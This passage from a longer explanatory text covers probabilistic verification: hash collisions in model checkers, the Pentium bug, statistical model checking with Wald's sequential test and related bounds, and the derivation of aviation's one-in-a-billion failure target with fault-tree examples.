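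The hash function has to be chosen at random, however, because states in a design tend to be very regular. Two states may differ only in that two processors have swapped roles, and a hash function that adds up the parts of the description will always give both the same value. Stern and Dill therefore picked their function at random from a family for which mathematicians had proved that any two different states share a value with probability at most 1 in 2ᵇ, where *b* is the number of bits in the value. Their calculation still assumes that states spread evenly over the table, and the experiment with the shrunken protocol tested that assumption. Dillinger and Manolios let users choose between a function from such a family and a popular one that is always fast but whose accuracy nobody has proved.

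Leslie Lamport, who had defended program proofs in 1979, later helped build a model checker that takes the same risk. *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications* (Yu, Manolios and Lamport, 1999) describes this tool, TLC, which stores a 64-bit fingerprint of each state it visits. Yu, Lamport and others had earlier spent two person-years on a cache coherence protocol and written about 6,000 lines of proof. They wanted a tool that would catch simple mistakes before anyone tried to prove a false statement. Engineers who barely knew that TLC existed had written a specification of another protocol, for a Compaq multiprocessor, and TLC found errors in it.

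TLC now prints an estimate of the collision probability after each run. According to *Fingerprint collision probability?*, a discussion on the tool's mailing list, TLC multiplies the number of distinct states by the number of repeat visits and divides by 2⁶⁴. Users who want a lower probability can run the check again with a different hash function, but deciding what is low enough "requires engineering judgment".

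In *Fingerprint collision*, Reddy (2025) asked the list whether a collision probability of 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ meant that a model was "good to go". Another user replied that a number that small means "impossible". That is right about collisions, but it doesn't show that the design works. TLC's formula implies that the number of distinct states multiplied by the number of repeat visits was only about 220,000, so the model was probably tiny. An even smaller model would have a lower collision probability, but it would be more likely to leave out the situation in which the design fails.

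### The Pentium bug

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, found that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions slightly wrong. The chip used a built-in table to work out each quotient, and five entries that should have been 2 were 0.

Intel defended the Pentium by calculating that random operands would trigger the error once in 9 billion divisions, so an ordinary spreadsheet user would see it about once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold computers containing the chip, assumed that users did far more divisions each day, on numbers more likely to trigger the error, and estimated once every 24 days. Both estimates concerned the same five faulty table entries but assumed different operational profiles, or patterns of use, which neither company controlled. In December 1994 Intel offered to replace the chips, and it took a charge of $475 million.

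Random testing was a poor way to find such an error. By the rule of three, testers would need to run about 27 billion divisions without an error to claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 9 billion go wrong, and a simulated chip runs far more slowly than a real one. Chip makers turned to proof for arithmetic. AMD obtained a machine-checked proof of the division algorithm in its K5, and Intel built up teams to verify its own arithmetic units. Arithmetic suits proof unusually well because an international standard defines the correct result of every operation. Few other parts of a processor have such a short and complete specification.

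### Random tests without a bound

For most of the rest of a chip, engineers rely heavily on constrained-random simulation. They specify which inputs are legal, and a program generates random legal inputs and feeds them to a simulated design. They also list situations that must occur during the tests, called coverage targets, such as an interrupt arriving while a buffer is full. If one doesn't occur, they adjust the constraints or write a test for it. In surveys that Siemens reported, the share of the industry using the technique rose from 41% to 69% by 2010.

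Chip testers also control the random choices, but they get no bound on the chance that a bug remains. Theorems guarantee that most random picks will expose a composite number in Rabin's test, or a difference between two circuits in the polynomial check. No such theorem exists for a processor, where a bug may need one exact sequence of events. Testers could use the rule of three to bound the failure rate on their test inputs, but they deliberately fill those inputs with rare and awkward cases, so the bound would not apply to ordinary use. Full coverage means only that every situation on the list has occurred, and a bug may remain in a situation that nobody listed.

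Chip designers now use both proof and simulation. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*, a 2023 account of an industry survey, reports that engineers used formal property checking, which includes model checking, in 35% of designs, and automatic formal tools, which look for standard kinds of mistake, in 32%. Siemens' *2024 Wilson Research Group IC/ASIC functional verification trend report* found that the use of formal methods was growing. Neither proof nor simulation is easy to apply to a whole chip. Exact methods run into state explosion, and Siemens (2016) observed that constrained-random simulation works well on blocks and subsystems but doesn't scale to the complete system.

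In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported that their first manufactured version was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Both surveys recruited participants in the same way. According to Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*, the share had earlier stayed between 30% and 33% for years, but those figures are hard to compare with the newer ones because the organisers changed their recruitment method in 2024. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), which drew on 604 participants, 320 of them working on custom chips, found that verification takes up about half of project time.

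Chip makers repeat manufacturing runs for many reasons, including power and timing problems, so the 5% doesn't measure how often verification misses a logical error. It does suggest that a finished test plan is weak evidence that few problems remain. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* offers one possible reason. Even when a design meets its coverage targets and passes its formal checks, the product can fail because hardware and software interact in ways that no team checked. In Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8% of participants reported using AI for this work beyond pilot projects, mostly for debugging, generating tests and analysing coverage, though only 9% described it as broadly integrated.

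### Faults that come at a steady rate

Chip makers do quote failure rates for physical faults. Neutrons from cosmic rays, and alpha particles from traces of radioactive material in the packaging, sometimes strike a memory cell and flip the bit stored in it. The cell is undamaged, and this can happen even if the design is correct. Engineers state the rate in FIT, the number of failures in a billion hours of operation. At 1,000 FIT, a single chip has an error like this about once in 114 years, but a data centre with 10,000 of these chips has one roughly every four days.

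Nobody controls these particles, but physicists can measure the rate at which they arrive. Engineers can put a chip in a beam many times more intense than natural radiation, count the upsets and scale the result down. With a beam a million times more intense, one hour is equivalent to more than a century of normal operation. Engineers can also add error-correcting codes, which repair most flipped bits, and calculate how many upsets will still get through. This calculation requires assumptions about how the chip will be used, because the harm an upset does depends on what the chip is doing at that moment.

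A design error has no natural rate of this kind, and testers can't make the situation that triggers it occur a million times more often unless they already know what that situation is.

### A yield target for an amplifier

Analogue circuits work with continuously varying voltages, and small differences in manufacturing change how they behave. Some copies of a correct design will always fall outside the specification. A manufacturer can test the copies and discard the bad ones, so the useful measure is the yield, the fraction of copies that meet the specification.

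Edmund Clarke, one of the inventors of model checking, worked with colleagues on a statistical way to check analog circuits. In *Analog Circuit Verification by Statistical Model Checking*, Wang, Komuravelli and colleagues (2011) tested an operational amplifier, a standard component that magnifies small voltage differences. They wrote its specifications in a temporal logic with time limits. One required the output to fall below 0.2 volts at some point and rise above 1 volt at another, both within 100 microseconds. For each specification, they asked whether at least 95% of manufactured circuits would meet it.

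A program drew random manufacturing variations, simulated the resulting amplifier and checked it against the formula. Designers usually simulated a fixed number of circuits, in this case 1,000, and estimated the yield from them. Wang and colleagues instead looked at the evidence after every simulation and stopped once it was strong enough to keep the probability of a wrong verdict below 1 in 1,000.

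In the run of 1,000, only 82.6% of the circuits met the limit on input offset voltage, a small built-in error in the amplifier. The new method rejected that specification after 31 simulations. It accepted a specification that all 1,000 circuits had met after 77 simulations. For the amplifier's gain, where 97.5% had passed, it needed 239 simulations, which took about five minutes.

The program uses a model of manufacturing variation to simulate random differences between circuits. If the model includes too little variation, the result will be too favourable however many circuits the program simulates. The program also needs more simulations when the true yield is close to the target. When Wang and colleagues tested whether 80% of circuits would meet the offset limit, close to the 82.6% they had measured, the program needed 9,933 simulations to reach a result.

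## How does statistical model checking reach a verdict from samples?

Wang and colleagues' amplifier test used statistical model checking, in which a program reaches a verdict from random runs of a model. The computer's random numbers determine which runs the program checks, so an unlucky sample can produce a wrong verdict. The user decides in advance how often that may happen.

### One run, one inspected item

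In *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*, Younes and Simmons (2002) borrowed a method from factory inspection. An inspector who wants to know whether a large batch contains too many faulty items tests a few at random and accepts or rejects the whole batch based on the results. Here the batch is every possible run of the model, and each simulated run is one tested item.

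Suppose the specification for the lock is that a waiting process gets in within 100 steps with probability at least 98%. The method then has three steps:

1. The simulator starts the model in its initial state and picks each event at random, using the probabilities in the model.
2. The program checks the temporal formula on that run. It can stop as soon as the process gets in or the 100 steps are over.
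3. It counts the run as a success or a failure, updates a score, and either announces a verdict or starts another run.

Let *p* be the true probability of success, which nobody knows. No practical number of runs could distinguish a *p* of 0.98 from one of 0.97999. Younes and Simmons therefore ask the user for an indifference region around the threshold, say from 0.97 to 0.99, and test one hypothesis against another:

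- H₀: *p* is at least 0.99.
- H₁: *p* is at most 0.97.

The user also sets two error bounds. The bound α is the highest acceptable chance of rejecting the specification when H₀ is true, and β is the highest acceptable chance of accepting it when H₁ is true. In *Ymer*, a set of slides on one of the first tools for the method, Younes calls these errors a false negative and a false positive. If *p* lies between 0.97 and 0.99, the test may return either verdict, and the user accepts either one.

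The score comes from the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. After *s* successes and *f* failures it is

*R* = (0.97/0.99)ˢ × (0.03/0.01)ᶠ.

This is the probability of the observed results if *p* is 0.97, divided by their probability if *p* is 0.99. Each success multiplies *R* by about 0.98, and each failure multiplies it by 3. The program accepts the specification when *R* falls to β/(1 − α) and rejects it when *R* rises to (1 − β)/α. With both errors at 1%, these limits are 1/99 and 99. (Younes and Simmons printed the two conditions the wrong way round in 2002.)

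If every run succeeds, the program accepts the specification after 226 runs, because ln 99 divided by ln(0.99/0.97) is about 225.2. Each failure raises the number of successes needed by about 54, because ln 3 divided by the same denominator is about 53.8. The program rejects the specification if five of the first 48 runs fail.

The number of runs therefore depends on how the system behaves. The test needs about 55 runs on average if *p* is 0.90, and about 490 if *p* is 0.99. It is slowest when *p* is about 0.982, taking around 1,000 runs, because the average effects of successes and failures on the score cancel out. A plan that fixes the number of runs and the allowed number of failures in advance would need about 1,000 runs whatever the value of *p* to keep the same error bounds.

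### Looking at the results after every run

Checking the results after every run and stopping when they look favorable is usually bad statistics, because each check is another chance to be misled by luck. Wald's limits account for this. Whenever a sequence of results ends in acceptance, *R* is at most 1/99, so a system with *p* = 0.97 is at most 1/99 as likely to produce that sequence as a system with *p* = 0.99. Summed over all such sequences, the chance of accepting the worse system is at most 1/99 of the chance of accepting the better one, and therefore at most 1/99. A system with an even lower *p* is less likely still to pass.

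The result is 1.01% rather than 1% because Wald's limits are slightly approximate. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) gives an example where the difference is larger. For a test with α set to 20% and β to 10%, the limits guarantee only that the error rates are at most 22.2% and 12.5%. In 10,000 simulated repetitions, however, the error rates were 17.5% and 8.2%.

The error bound α limits the probability that the test rejects a specification that clearly holds. This is easy to confuse with the probability that a rejected specification holds, which is how Younes and Simmons themselves defined α at one point. Suppose a team tests 10,000 designs with both error rates at 1%, and only 100 of the designs are good. About 99 good designs pass, but so do about 99 of the 9,900 bad ones, so about half of the accepted designs are bad. The chance that an accepted design is good depends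 on how common good designs were among those tested, which the test doesn't measure.

A specification can also contain one probability inside another, such as "with probability 90%, the system stays in states from which it recovers with probability 99%". To judge each run of the outer test, the program must carry out an inner test, which may itself be wrong. Younes and Simmons widened the limits to allow for these mistakes. If the outer test needs 500 runs and each of them needs 500 inner runs, the total is 250,000, and it grows with every further level of nesting. Younes and Simmons thought this tolerable because specifications rarely have more than one level.

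### Estimating the probability

Sometimes the user wants to know the probability itself rather than whether it passes a threshold. In 2004 Thomas Hérault and colleagues proposed estimating it from a number of runs chosen in advance. The usual formula rests on an inequality that Okamoto proved in 1959. If *n* independent runs have success probability *p*, the chance that the observed share of successes differs from *p* by *e* or more is at most 2 exp(−2*ne*²). Requiring this to be no more than *d* gives

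*n* ≥ ln(2/*d*) / (2*e*²).

For an error of at most one percentage point with 95% confidence, *e* is 0.01 and *d* is 0.05, so the program needs 18,445 runs. Halving *e* would quadruple that number, but cutting *d* to a tenth, for 99.5% confidence, would add only about 11,500 runs.

The size of the model does not appear in the formula, so a model with a billion states needs no more runs than one with ten, although each run may take longer.

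### Starting from a belief

Paolo Zuliani, André Platzer and Edmund Clarke developed a Bayesian version. The user starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of *p*, and the program updates it after every run. If the specification requires *p* to be at least 0.99, a user with a uniform prior on values between 0 and 1 starts with a 1% belief that the specification holds. After *n* successes in a row, that belief is 1 − 0.99ⁿ⁺¹, which reaches 99% after 458 runs. With a more favourable prior, equivalent to having already seen 68 successes, the belief starts at 50% and reaches 99% after only 390 runs.

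For a yes-or-no verdict, the program uses the Bayes factor, which is the odds after the runs that the specification holds, divided by the odds before them. It stops when this ratio passes a chosen limit in either direction. A high Bayes factor doesn't always mean a strong belief. If the user starts with a 1% belief that the specification holds, 69 successes in a row raise the Bayes factor above 100, but the belief only just passes 50%.

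For the amplifier, Wang and colleagues' program accepted after 77 successes in a row, exactly the number this method requires for a yield target of 95%, an even prior and a limit of 1,000. The Bayesian test has no indifference region, and its error bound of 1 in 1,000 applies to the average over the bad yields that the prior allows. A circuit with a yield of 94.9%, just below the target, would pass all of the first 77 simulations 1.8% of the time. The average can still be within the bound because the prior gives such near misses little weight compared with all the much worse yields.

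### The case for simulation

In *Statistical probabilistic model checking with a focus on time-bounded properties*, Younes and Simmons (2006) conceded that they could not guarantee a correct verdict but could "at least bound the probability" of an incorrect one. They argued that this risk of error was worth accepting because numerical methods scale poorly as models grow and work only for restricted classes of systems. A simulator needs to store only the current state, so state explosion doesn't exhaust its memory.

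Numerical methods remain better for some problems. In *Numerical vs. Statistical Probabilistic Model Checking* (Younes, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2006), developers of Ymer and PRISM compared numerical and statistical methods in theory and on case studies. They noted that earlier comparisons had mostly treated simulation as a way to estimate a probability. But checking a CSL specification only requires deciding whether the probability passes a threshold, so a sequential test can often give a quick answer with some uncertainty.

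To calculate the chance of an event before a deadline, the standard numerical method sweeps through the whole model repeatedly, with more sweeps for a longer deadline. A simulator follows a single path over the same period, but repeats this for every run. As a rough guide, the numerical method is therefore faster when the model has fewer transitions than the test needs runs, and simulation is faster when the model has far more. The numerical method is also better suited to high precision, because one more decimal place requires a hundred times as many simulated runs but only a little more numerical calculation. Younes and colleagues proposed combining the two methods for specifications with one probability inside another.

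Simulated runs are independent, so many computers can share the work. The developers of Vesta, another early tool, used a fixed number of runs partly because that makes the work easier to divide. Legay and Delahaye report that Younes showed how to run sequential tests in parallel too. Counting results in the order they arrive can bias these tests, because failures may take more or less time to simulate than successes. If failures finish sooner, the early results will contain too many of them. Counting results in an order fixed beforehand avoids this bias.

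Users choose the error bounds, which was probably the argument that appealed most to people used to proofs. As with Rabin's primality test, they can make the error very small with modest extra computation. In the lock example, reducing both errors from 1% to one in a million raises the number of straight successes needed from 226 to 677. Younes and Simmons suggested starting with loose bounds for a quick answer and tightening them if the result mattered.

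### When someone else has collected the runs

These guarantees assume that the analyst can generate more runs. In 2004 Koushik Sen, Mahesh Viswanathan and Gul Agha extended the approach to "black-box" systems, for which the analyst has only a fixed set of recorded runs. Younes argued that their solution was incorrect and published another.

When the number of runs is already fixed, the analyst can't choose the error bounds in advance. Younes's alternative drops the indifference region and sets the pass mark so that a system exactly on the threshold is about equally likely to pass or fail. The analyst then reports how strongly the runs support the verdict. Suppose the specification requires 99% success and the analyst receives 500 recorded runs with two failures. A system exactly on the threshold would average five failures, so this one passes. But a system on the threshold would have two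 or fewer failures about 12% of the time, so the support is weak. With 1,000 runs, that probability would fall to 0.3%.

Neither figure is the probability that the verdict is wrong. Both are valid only if the operator didn't delete failures or record only on quiet days, and the analyst can't check this from the successes and failures alone.

Legay and Delahaye side with Younes in this dispute, though they took most of their overview from Younes's doctoral thesis. They also cite experiments in which Vesta, the tool from Sen's group, was slower than Ymer and chose the wrong hypothesis more often. Those experiments used models that could produce fresh runs, so they don't settle the dispute about recorded runs.

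### Failures too rare to simulate

Rare failures are difficult to measure because they require so many runs. Estimating a small probability *p* to within 10% of its value, with 95% confidence, takes about 384/*p* runs. The lock with the faulty memory cell has a collision in 1 of 20,000 contested entries, so the estimate takes about 7.7 million simulated entries. If collisions occurred once in a billion entries, it would take 384 billion.

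Importance sampling makes the rare event more common in the simulation and then corrects for the change. Suppose the simulated memory cell loses half of all writes, instead of 1 in 10,000. A collision also requires the second process to move first, which happens half the time, so a quarter of the simulated entries end in a collision. The program counts each one as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, of a collision, because a lost write is that much less likely in the real lock. The average is 0.25 × 0.0002, which is 1 in 20,000, as before, but the program now needs only about 1,150 simulated entries to get within 10%.

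The analyst has to know which events to make more common. Suppose the lock also has an unknown timing bug that causes a collision in 1 of 20,000 entries when the memory cell works properly. The true risk is then about 1 in 10,000. In the altered simulation the cell works only half the time, so the bug causes a collision in only 1 of 40,000 entries, and about 97% of the time a sample of 1,150 entries will contain no such collision. The estimate will then be half the true risk, usually with a narrow confidence interval that doesn't reflect the missing collisions.

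In splitting, the analyst keeps the model's probabilities unchanged and divides the path to failure into stages, such as a queue reaching 10, 20 and then 30 messages before it overflows. The program starts many runs, saves the states of those that reach the first stage, starts many new runs from those states, and repeats this for each later stage. If failure is the sixth stage and a tenth of the runs in each round reach the next stage, the estimated chance of failure is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With 1,000 runs in each round, the program needs only 6,000 partial runs.

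This works when a system approaches failure gradually, through stages the analyst can recognise. It helps little with the faulty memory cell, where a single lost write takes the lock from normal operation to a near-collision. Later sections cover related methods that engineers use to simulate aircraft encounters and test self-driving cars.

Both methods also complicate the statistics. Okamoto's inequality applies to ordinary runs because each counts as 0 or 1, but importance sampling can give a few runs very large weights. Budde and colleagues left sound error bounds for rare-event methods to future work.

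### Choices that nobody made at random

A simulator also needs a rule for resolving choices the model leaves open. If it uses a fair coin toss to choose between the processes in the faulty lock, no number of runs will reveal that a hostile scheduler doubles the risk.

One response is to define the choices as random. *Stochastic Semantics and Statistical Model Checking for Networks of Priced Timed Automata* (David, Larsen and colleagues, 2011) did this for UPPAAL, a tool for checking systems with timing constraints. In UPPAAL's models, an engineer often gives only the shortest and longest time an action can take. The statistical version, UPPAAL SMC, treats every delay in that range as equally likely. If there is no upper limit, it draws the delay from an exponential distribution, the usual model when the time already waited doesn't affect the time remaining. Each component draws its own delay,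 and the component with the shortest delay moves first.

David and colleagues illustrated this with two people who share a hammer and race to drive in three nails. Each takes between 59 and 150 seconds, so an exact check of the time limits can't tell them apart. When the tool chooses delays at random, one wins 59% of the time. That figure depends on the tool's assumption that delays are spread evenly, which the engineer neither wrote into the original model nor measured. The result is useful if real delays follow that pattern.

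Henriques, Martins and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes*, searched for choices that would lead the system to break its specification. Their algorithm settles the open choices, which turns the decision process into an ordinary Markov chain, and then applies statistical model checking to that chain. They reported that it scaled well in cases where numerical methods that store models compactly did not. If the search finds a policy that breaks the specification, further runs can confirm the violation to any confidence the user wants. If it finds none, one may still exist, and the error bound for the final test doesn't cover that possibility.

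### Runs that never end

Simulation suits specifications with a deadline, because each run can be classified as a success or a failure by then. If a specification says only that a process must "eventually" gain access, a run in which the process is still waiting after a million steps has neither succeeded nor failed. Younes and Simmons excluded specifications without deadlines from their 2002 method.

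Sen's group later handled them by adding extra probabilities to the model, which Legay and Delahaye describe as extremely slow. Another approach is to detect when a run has entered a set of states that it can never leave. Budde and colleagues note that a program can do this statistically if it is given, for example, the smallest transition probability in the model, but it then has to store the states it has visited, which may use up the memory that simulation was supposed to save. In practice, most models for verification have simple dead ends that a simulator can detect immediately.

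### Trusting the simulator

The error bounds also assume that the simulator produces runs with the right probabilities. As with the amplifier, extra runs can't correct a mistake in the model and only make the user more confident in the wrong answer.

Supporters can reply that a numerical model checker has the same problem, and that simulation makes it easier to avoid. Legay and Delahaye point out that the method needs only a system that can run. An engineer can therefore test the program itself, with its real timing and data structures, instead of a simplified mathematical model. This removes some modelling mistakes, but the engineer still has to choose the inputs, so the operational profile is just as uncertain.

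### Tools that missed their own confidence levels

Statistical model checking replaces certainty with a stated chance of error, so a tool is unsound if its real chance of error is higher than stated. Budde and colleagues found many unsound tools and listed each tool's default methods. Of the eight tools that could estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs, five used a sound method. When the user set the precision and the tool chose the number of runs, only two of ten did. The table shows some of the defaults.

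| Tool | Fixed number of runs | Runs until a set precision |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Student's *t* interval: unsound | Student's *t*, checked after each run: unsound |
| UPPAAL SMC | Clopper–Pearson interval: sound | Clopper–Pearson, checked after each run: unsound |
| Plasma Lab | Okamoto's inequality: sound | Okamoto's inequality: sound |
| SMC Storm | Not offered | Chen's method: no failures found, but no full proof |

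The Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, uses the exact probabilities of each possible number of successes. When the number of runs is fixed, it contains the true value of *p* at least as often as its confidence level states, whatever that value is. UPPAAL SMC's other setting loses this guarantee because it recalculates the interval after each run and stops when it is narrow enough. Unlike Wald's limits, the interval does not account for these repeated checks. It is also narrowest when nearly all results agree. At 90% confidence and a margin of five percentage points, 29 successes in a row are enough to stop, while an even split of successes and failures needs almost 300 runs. A lucky streak can therefore distort the estimate and end the test before later runs correct it.

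Averages such as expected reward are harder to estimate, because one rare, extreme outcome can dominate them. In one example from Budde and colleagues, a tiny model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an enormous reward, and the textbook 95% confidence interval is based on 500 runs. About 61% of the time, all 500 runs miss the large reward and the interval lies far too low, so it contains the true average only 39% of the time.

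To see whether this happened on ordinary models, Budde and colleagues took 44 benchmark problems about expected rewards and repeated each analysis 5,000 times at a 95% confidence level. With 1,000 runs per analysis, the textbook interval contained the true value clearly less than 95% of the time on 10 problems, and 90.8% of the time on the worst. Stopping when the interval looked narrow enough fell clearly short of 95% on 16 problems, with a worst result of 72.3%.

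For estimating probabilities, they recommended calculating in advance how many runs the Clopper–Pearson interval needs in the worst case. For an error of one percentage point at 95% confidence, it needs 9,701 runs, compared with 18,445 using Okamoto's inequality, so the sound method need not be slow. A tool can reduce the number further by using part of its allowed error for a rough first estimate, then planning the remaining runs from that estimate.

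For expected rewards with known limits, Budde and colleagues recommended the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the error in the whole distribution of outcomes at once. The tool then calculates the lowest and highest averages that fit within that bound. If rewards have no known upper limit, the tool can still give a sound lower bound but not an upper one, because a run it hasn't sampled could have a huge reward. They built these methods into their tool, modes, and none of the sound methods fell short on the benchmarks.

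Researchers had developed a series of algorithms to correct the faulty stopping rule in value iteration. Budde and colleagues observed that soundness in statistical model checking had received comparatively little attention, perhaps because errors there are harder to notice. A numerical tool with a bad stopping rule gives the same wrong answer every time, so someone can catch the error by comparing it with the right answer. Because a statistical tool is expected to be wrong occasionally, a user would have to repeat an analysis hundreds of times to discover that it was wrong too often.

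### From research tools to industry

The method spread quickly among researchers. In *Statistical Approaches for Probabilistic Model Checking*, Nimal (2010) compared several statistical techniques, extended them to rewards and added them to PRISM. UPPAAL SMC followed in 2011 and included Wald's test. David and colleagues reported that the tool was much faster than PRISM's new test on a set of scheduling problems. Plasma Lab offered statistical model checking as a library that other programs could use. By 2018, when Larsen and Legay published *Statistical Model Checking the 2018 Edition!*, the subject had its own track, in its fourth edition, at a regular conference on formal methods.

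Evidence of industrial use is thinner. Budde and colleagues list applications to hardware, biology and cybersecurity, and mention that SMC Storm, a newer tool for robotic systems, is being developed in an industrial setting. Researchers have also used the method to study railway maintenance and clock synchronisation in an aircraft cabin network. Such studies show that the method can handle systems too large or irregular for numerical methods. They are weaker evidence that companies rely on its verdicts, because a researcher can analyse a company's design without the company basing any decision on the result.

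## How did aviation come to write a failure rate into its safety rules?

Airworthiness rules are the safety standards that an aircraft design has to meet before it can carry passengers. The early ones specified what engineers had to build. *Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) quotes one that required guards on chain sprockets to keep the chain from jamming. Aircraft systems were simple then, and most worked separately, so an inspector could judge them one at a time. Regulators also applied a single-fault criterion, under which no single failure may bring the aircraft down.

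Electrical power was harder to judge because many systems depended on it. American rules began to require systems needed for safe flight to keep working after "any probable malfunction". This brought probability into the rules, but they gave no figure for it.

### Landing in fog

Around 1960, British companies were developing autopilots that could land an airliner when the crew could not see the runway. The Air Registration Board, which then set Britain's airworthiness requirements, had to decide how reliable these autopilots should be. R. W. Howard and G. S. Bishop sent one of its committees a paper on the question in March 1960 (cited in Howard, 1992, *Breaking through the 10⁶ barrier*). The Board's first paper of requirements followed in November 1961, according to the references in Tait (1994), *Reliability, safety and civil aviation*.

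The Board wanted the risk of a fatal accident during an automatic landing to be less than one in ten million. Lumsden's *Autoland Development for the VC10* reports this figure but not how the Board arrived at it. Mayes (1968) wrote in *Autolanding and Safety* that the requirements for blind landing were still only technical notes and drafts, because the Board was reluctant to devise arbitrary rules for such a new operation. A numerical target let the Board state how safe the landing had to be without prescribing a design, and manufacturers chose different ones. The Hawker Siddeley Trident had three autopilot channels, while the Vickers VC10 had two, with equipment to monitor each.

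No practical flight trial could show that a system met the target. The VC10 made just over 150 automatic touchdowns in the first phase of its trials. By the rule of three, even 150 landings without a failure give an upper bound of only 1 in 50 on the failure rate, and a bound of one in ten million would take 30 million such landings. The case for safety therefore had to rest mainly on calculation.

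Suppose a landing depends on the autopilot for its last 30 seconds. A single autopilot would have to average about 83,000 hours between failures to fail in no more than one in ten million landings. If there are two autopilots and either can finish the landing alone, an accident requires both to fail. Each can then fail in one of about 3,160 landings, because 1/3,160 squared is about one in ten million. Each therefore needs to average only about 26 hours between failures. As Lumsden puts it, duplication brought the reliability required of one autopilot down to practical levels.

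This multiplication is valid only if the monitors catch every failure and the two autopilots fail independently. The VC10's designers gave the autopilots separate power supplies and circuits so that one fault would not affect both. But when the first autopilot disconnected, the second was often slightly out of step, and the aircraft's movement during the changeover made the second disconnect too. Unwanted disconnections never became rare enough for landings in the lowest visibility, and engineers took too long to find out whether each modification had helped. British Airways removed automatic landing from its VC10s in 1973, probably in large part because their routes seldom needed it.

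### A budget of one in a billion

Concorde had many more complex systems, and British regulators set a target for all of them together. Their standard dates from July 1969. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current US advisory circular on the subject, includes a short history of the target. Daniels (2024), in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, quotes the reasoning in the European guidance:

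1. Serious accidents with operational or airframe-related causes happened about once in a million flight hours.
2. About 10% of them were due to the aircraft's systems, which makes one in ten million hours.
3. New designs should be no worse, so the risk from all systems together should be at most one in ten million per hour.
4. An aircraft has about a hundred possible failure conditions that would be catastrophic. If they share the total equally, each may occur at most once in a billion hours.

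The accident rate and the 10% came from records, although both are round numbers. Requiring new aircraft to be no worse than old ones was a policy choice. The hundred failure conditions and their equal shares were conventions, and the European guidance states that regulators assumed the hundred "arbitrarily". They did so to give each team a fixed share against which to check its own system. Otherwise, nobody could have told whether a design met the overall target until engineers had analysed every system and added up the results.

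The convention matters when a design has many more or fewer than a hundred such conditions. If each condition were exactly at its limit, a design with 20 of them would use a fifth of the total, while a design with 500 would reach five times the total even though each condition passed individually.

Vincent reaches the same limit from different data. Vincent puts the 1970s accident rate at about four per million hours from all causes. A tenth of that is four per ten million, so here the target of one per ten million is an improvement on the past. The two accident rates count different things and needn't conflict. Still, regulators could defend the same limit with starting figures that differed by a factor of four, so the data determined little more than the limit's order of magnitude.

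In *Systematic Safety*, a book that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority published in 1982, E. Lloyd and W. Tye checked the result against the life of a fleet. Ladkin (2024) quotes the passage in the same mailing-list discussion. If 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year, the fleet flies 300,000 hours a year. At one catastrophe per ten million hours, the fleet would have one about every 33 years, which Lloyd and Tye considered close to "virtually never".

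Fleets have since grown, and Ladkin puts the number of Boeing 787s in service at 1,115. If each flew 3,000 hours a year and its systems used up the whole budget, the fleet would have a catastrophe about every three years. Over 30 years the fleet would fly about 100 million hours, so even a single failure condition exactly at the limit would have about a 10% chance of occurring. The hourly limit has stayed the same while "virtually never" has become harder to achieve. The FAA says the figures are not goals or expectations for the accident rate, and asks manufacturers to show that a catastrophic failure is not anticipated during the entire life of all aircraft of the type.

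### Matching the limit to the harm

The FAA first attached numbers to these terms in September 1982. The US regulation requires a catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable" and not to result from a single failure. The one-in-a-billion figure is in the advisory circular, which has no legal force and describes one acceptable way to comply.

A catastrophic failure condition is one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The FAA normally puts any failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing in this class. Less severe failures may happen more often:

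| Class | Typical effects | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million |
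| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | About 1 in a billion |

European regulators had a separate "hazardous" class for decades before the FAA added it in 2024. The limits are deliberately loose. For a catastrophic failure condition, the FAA may accept a result up to three times the limit as "on the order of" one in a billion. It does not ask for a calculation for minor failures, because airliners already meet that limit through ordinary industry practice.

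### A small fault tree

A manufacturer begins with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list what the aircraft and its systems do, ask what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong, and assign each failure condition to a severity class. For the two most severe classes, they usually also estimate a probability, often with a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a failure condition to the events that could cause it. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, and an OR gate joins events that are each enough on their own.

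Suppose that an aircraft needs at least one of two identical control channels, and that losing both is catastrophic. Each channel fails about once in 100,000 hours, an average flight lasts two hours, and both channels work at take-off. The fault tree has one AND gate:

- The chance that a given channel fails during a flight is 2/100,000, or 2 × 10⁻⁵.
- The chance that both fail is (2 × 10⁻⁵)², or 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight.
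- Dividing by two hours gives 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, a fifth of the limit.

The randomness comes from components physically failing, as it did with neutrons striking memory chips. Airlines operate many copies of a component and can count how often it fails. Engineers can then estimate a one-in-a-billion probability by multiplying two much larger ones that they can measure, without having to observe the rare event.

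Designers and airlines also have some control over the result. Suppose that the second channel is a standby that can fail unnoticed, and that mechanics test it every 500 hours. When the first channel fails, there is on average a 1 in 400 chance that the standby has already failed. The risk rises to 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, 25 times the limit. Testing the standby every 20 hours would bring the risk back to the limit of one in a billion per hour.

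The assumption that the channels fail independently is the weakest part of the calculation. If 1% of each channel's failures come from something that disables both, such as a fire or a fluid leak, the aircraft loses both channels about once in ten million hours. That is 500 times the rate in the original fault tree.

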